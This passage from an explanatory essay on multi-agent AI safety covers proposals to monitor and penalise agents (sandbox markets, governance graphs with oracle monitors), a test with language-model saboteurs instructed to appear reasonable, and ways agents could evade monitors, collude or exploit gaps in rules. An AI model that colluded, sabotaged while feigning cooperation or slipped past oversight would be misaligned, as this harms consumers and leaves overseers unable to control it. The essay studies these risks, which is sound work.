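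The market would also charge agents for externalities. In one example, agents share a database, and an agent that fills it with repetitive text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. Suppose one useless entry costs each of 10,000 users a hundredth of a cent. The total damage is $1, but an agent that can write for free has no incentive to avoid it. Tomašev and colleagues propose a fee that rises with how much the new text overlaps with what is already in the database, so text that is 95% redundant would be expensive to add. They admit that repetition is sometimes useful and that each kind of problem would need its own estimate of what information is worth.

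If the sandbox market were completely closed, its agents could not harm anyone outside it, but they could not do much for anyone either. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want people to check outputs that affect the real world, but concede that this may become impossible at high volumes. If 10,000 agents each made one outside request an hour and each check took two minutes, more than 330 people would have to be on duty at all times. Sandboxes can also leak, as OpenAI's did in the July 2026 incident.

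Tomašev and colleagues point out that several imperfect layers can give strong protection if they fail independently. Suppose each of the four layers misses one attack in ten. If the misses are unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. But if half of each layer's misses come from a shared weakness, perhaps because all four rely on the same AI model to spot trouble, about one attack in 20 gets through. That is 500 times as many, even though each layer performs just as well as before when tested alone.

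The paper reports no test of the whole design and says that many of the measures still need development. It also addresses a future network much larger than today's. Some parts, such as trading halts and bonds, have long been used elsewhere, but we don't know how well they would work together on AI agents.

### Penalties from outside the agent

*Institutional AI* builds on this proposal and focuses on enforcement. It uses a distinction between norms and rules from Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, who studied how human institutions state their requirements. A norm states who must do what and when, while a rule also states what happens to anyone who disobeys. Training can teach an AI model norms, but a model under pressure may not follow them. *Institutional AI* therefore adds consequences for disobeying that do not depend on what the model has learned.

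It does this with a "governance graph", a public diagram of the standings an agent can have and the ways it can move between them. In one version, an agent can be active, warned, fined or suspended, and good behaviour can restore it to active. A machine-readable document, the manifest, states what is forbidden. One program, the oracle, monitors the agents' actions and messages for violations. Another, the controller, imposes the penalty and changes the agent's standing.

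The designer has to choose how many standings the graph includes. With only two, active and suspended, it needs about three settings, but a small pricing anomaly gets the same punishment as deliberate market manipulation. An aggressive agent may also accept an occasional suspension and carry on as before. The version with four standings can respond more proportionately, but it needs at least 18 settings, and someone could get any of them wrong.

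The mathematical condition for success is simple. If the penalty is larger than the most any agent could gain by breaking the rule, every agent does best by obeying. However, this assumes that the oracle catches every violation. If it catches violations with probability *p* and the agent keeps its gain, the condition becomes

penalty > gain / *p*.

Suppose an agent can gain $10,000 by cheating. A $12,000 penalty would deter it if it were always caught. If the oracle catches one violation in four, the average penalty per violation is $3,000, and the penalty would have to exceed $40,000. If the agent's owner has put up a $20,000 bond and can lose nothing more, the agent would still find cheating worthwhile.

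The condition also covers only the case where one agent breaks the rules while all the others obey. In the earlier example of two petrol stations, a station that raises its price alone loses its customers, so even a tiny fine would seem large enough. But if both raise their prices, each earns €300 a day more. To deter collusion, the fine has to exceed what agents can gain as a group, which is harder to estimate.

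*Institutional AI* claims that its method becomes more attractive as the number of agents grows. Checking every pair among 1,000 agents would take 499,500 tests. A graph with four standings has at most 16 possible transitions, no matter how many agents use it, so designers could verify it once and then only monitor the agents. The advantage is smaller than this comparison implies, because more agents can form larger cartels and find more ways around a rule. Penalties that worked for ten agents may be too small for 1,000.

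The researchers have tested governance graphs in the Cournot market described earlier, where severe collusion became much rarer. They have so far only proposed their other main idea, which is to train new models on records of agents that behaved well under such rules. They also plan tests on the spread of fake news and on credit markets.

### Testing a decision process

Safety researchers often test an AI system by having one team attack its safeguards while another defends them. A system-level evaluation applies the same method to a process, such as voting or scientific peer review, to measure whether the process still works under attack, regardless of who takes part.

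Researchers have tried this in a small experiment with ten language-model agents. Over 30 rounds, the agents decided together how to invest shared resources, and the group's survival depended on choosing well. A simulated prediction market gave them unreliable hints about which investments were good. The share of agents instructed to ruin the group while appearing reasonable ranged from zero to 90%. The experiment compared a vote by everyone, a vote by elected representatives, and a system in which agents could lend their votes to others who had performed well.

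Decision-making broke down only when the share of saboteurs was very high, but the saboteurs kept drifting back to cooperation despite their instructions. If six of the ten agents were saboteurs and each voted for the harmful option only a third of the time, there would be on average two harmful votes against eight sensible ones, and almost any voting system would look robust. The experiment therefore shows how such a test could be set up, but it provides little evidence of how well voting withstands determined attackers.

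The researchers want better attackers next, and eventually want to test one process against another, such as a misinformation campaign against the institutions that are supposed to correct it. They also hope to simulate proposed policies before governments adopt them. That would require much more realistic agents, because a policy that works on cooperative language models might fail with people or with more capable AI.

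### Networks of care

The AI safety researcher Sahil starts from protections that already exist. Abram Demski, who explains Sahil's ideas in *What, if not agency?*, gives the example of an infection. The immune system attacks it before the person notices. If that fails, the person may treat it, then relatives may help, then doctors. Medical research and public health laws support all of them. Demski calls this a distributed network of care and thinks good technology should keep such networks healthy.

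We can use this idea by asking which problems the network can handle, without deciding which of its parts are agents. Demski notes that people or machines can fool a network of care, overpower it or act faster than it can respond. During the San Francisco power cut, problems arose faster than one such network, Waymo's remote workers, could handle them.

Demski describes AI risks as "indifference risks", in which a harmful decision isn't connected to anything that could correct it. An AI system might understand what people value without caring, or a person might misuse AI when nobody is strong enough to stop them. Demski and Sahil would rather have AI that extends what people can do than AI that acts in their place. Sahil also encourages people to make their own software with AI, so they depend less on large technology companies whose products may not serve them well.

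Some people, including Demski, have made simple programs of this kind, but the larger idea is untested. Demski offers no way to measure how healthy a network of care is, so a designer could not yet use the idea to choose between two market rules. One commenter worried that custom software for everyone would make the causes of harm harder to trace. The plan also assumes that AI systems will not turn against people in the next few years. Sahil thinks AI will be slow to develop an effective drive to protect itself, but Demski doubts his argument.

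### What experts and one government think

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers.

The category closest to the argument about non-agentic systems is "multi-agent risks", which includes collusion, cascading failures and selection pressures among AI systems. The experts did not rate it among the five most severe risks, but they did include "competitive dynamics", which averaged 3.49 out of 5, the same as dangerous AI capabilities and as weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in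 losses, by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures. With practical, cost-effective measures, they estimated a 7% chance.

This supports the argument less strongly than it seems to. The study defines competitive dynamics as a race between AI developers or states, not competition between AI-run firms in ordinary markets. The experts rated only risks they claimed to know about, with 68 claiming expertise in competitive dynamics, and people who study a danger may overestimate it. The large drop suggests that the experts think the race can be slowed or made safer, but Saeri and colleagues note that a risk with a high initial figure has more room to fall.

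The study more clearly supports involving more kinds of authorities. The experts assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards in AI models cannot remove the market forces that concentrate power and increase inequality. They think these forces should be addressed through competition policy, labour protections and other forms of governance.

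In August 2026 Australia's industry department published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which it had funded but did not commit to acting on. The report groups deployments of AI agents by how much governance the agents share. An insurer that uses only its own agents to process claims can change or stop any of them. If those agents join a marketplace with other companies' agents, the insurer depends on rules that all the companies have accepted. On the open internet no single body governs all the agents, and the insurer has to rely on public infrastructure, such as common standards for identifying them.

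With each step, the insurer can apply a smaller share of the useful controls. This fits DeepMind's reason for leaving out structural risks. But Reid and colleagues also identify who could act on each risk, and where nobody can. They deliberately make no policy recommendations and do not rank these risks against other dangers from AI. The report is therefore evidence that a government finds the problem worth studying, and it could help officials decide where new rules are needed.

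### The case against widening

Economists and regulators have worked on these problems for a long time, and AI researchers who ignored their experience would probably produce worse versions of the same solutions. Much of the market design in Tomašev and colleagues comes from this earlier work, including taxes on externalities, trading halts and small taxes on transactions. Even the midnight surge has a known remedy. Since 2022, rules in Great Britain have required new home chargers to wait for a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before they start charging. In the example, this would turn a sudden jump of 700 megawatts into a rise of about 70 megawatts a minute.

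But economists and regulators know much less about how AI agents respond to their rules. A simple car charger waits when the rule tells it to. An AI agent told to minimise the electricity bill might notice that the rule covers only car chargers, fill a home battery at midnight, and charge the car from that. AI could also widen gaps in some laws, such as price-fixing laws that require proof of an agreement. AI researchers could be most useful by testing which rules agents can get around, while people who know the market decide what the rules should achieve.

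Widening the scope of safety work could also take effort away from more important problems. If Christiano is right that the worst outcomes depend on misaligned AI, moving alignment researchers to market design could make those outcomes more likely. The wider proposals also need alignment, which is why the safeguarded market sets minimum standards for each agent.

How much alignment research would lose depends on who does the new work. If a grid engineer studies the midnight surge, alignment loses nobody. If 20 of 1,000 alignment researchers move to a field of 20 people, alignment loses 2% of its researchers and the other field doubles in size. That could be a good trade if the smaller field has useful questions that nobody is working on, and a bad one if its problems are political and more research would not solve them. The Delphi study cannot settle this because it did not cover which measures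 would work or what they would cost. In the meantime, it makes sense to start with cheap measures, such as testing agents from different companies together before they are released.

A deeper difficulty is defining an aligned market when its users want different things. *Institutional AI* defines the best outcome as the one with the highest total payoff for the agents in the game. By this definition, collusion between the two petrol stations is the best outcome, because it earns them the most and the drivers who pay the higher prices are not in the game. The Cournot experiment also measured harm to consumers, but the definition does not settle whose losses count, and that is a political decision someone has to make.

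Many safeguards can avoid this problem, however. Drivers and pedestrians disagree about how long a traffic light should stay green, but both want it to work. Almost nobody benefits from a blackout or from share trades at less than a penny. Designers can start by preventing failures like these, but that will not tell them how high a rent or a road toll should be. Researchers can work out who would gain and lose under each rule, and an elected government or another legitimate body would have to choose.

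Central safeguards could become dangerous if the wrong people controlled them. A registry that can exclude unsafe agents can also exclude those of a competitor or political critic. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture the safeguards and disable them or use them as weapons. Even with practical measures in place, the Delphi experts put the chance of catastrophe at 11% from concentrated power and 7% from competitive dynamics. Safety work should therefore avoid reducing the risks of competition by giving one organisation control over every agent.

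Dividing the authority would help. Suppose five overseers can pause the market, and each has a 10% chance of being captured. If any of them can order a pause alone, there is a 41% chance that a captured overseer could shut the market down for bad reasons. If all five must agree, there is the same chance that a captured overseer could block a needed pause. If three must agree, the chance of either problem is less than 1%. But this works only if the overseers are independent. A government that appoints all five, or an AI model that advises all five, could undo the benefit.

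Proposals also conflict over secrecy. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact conditions that trigger an intervention, because agents could learn to stay just below a known limit. *Institutional AI* proposes making the rules public so that anyone can check them. Hidden limits make it easier for a captured overseer to punish an opponent and invent a reason afterwards. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the prohibitions and penalties, keep the monitoring methods secret, and let a court or an independent auditor examine those methods whenever an owner appeals.
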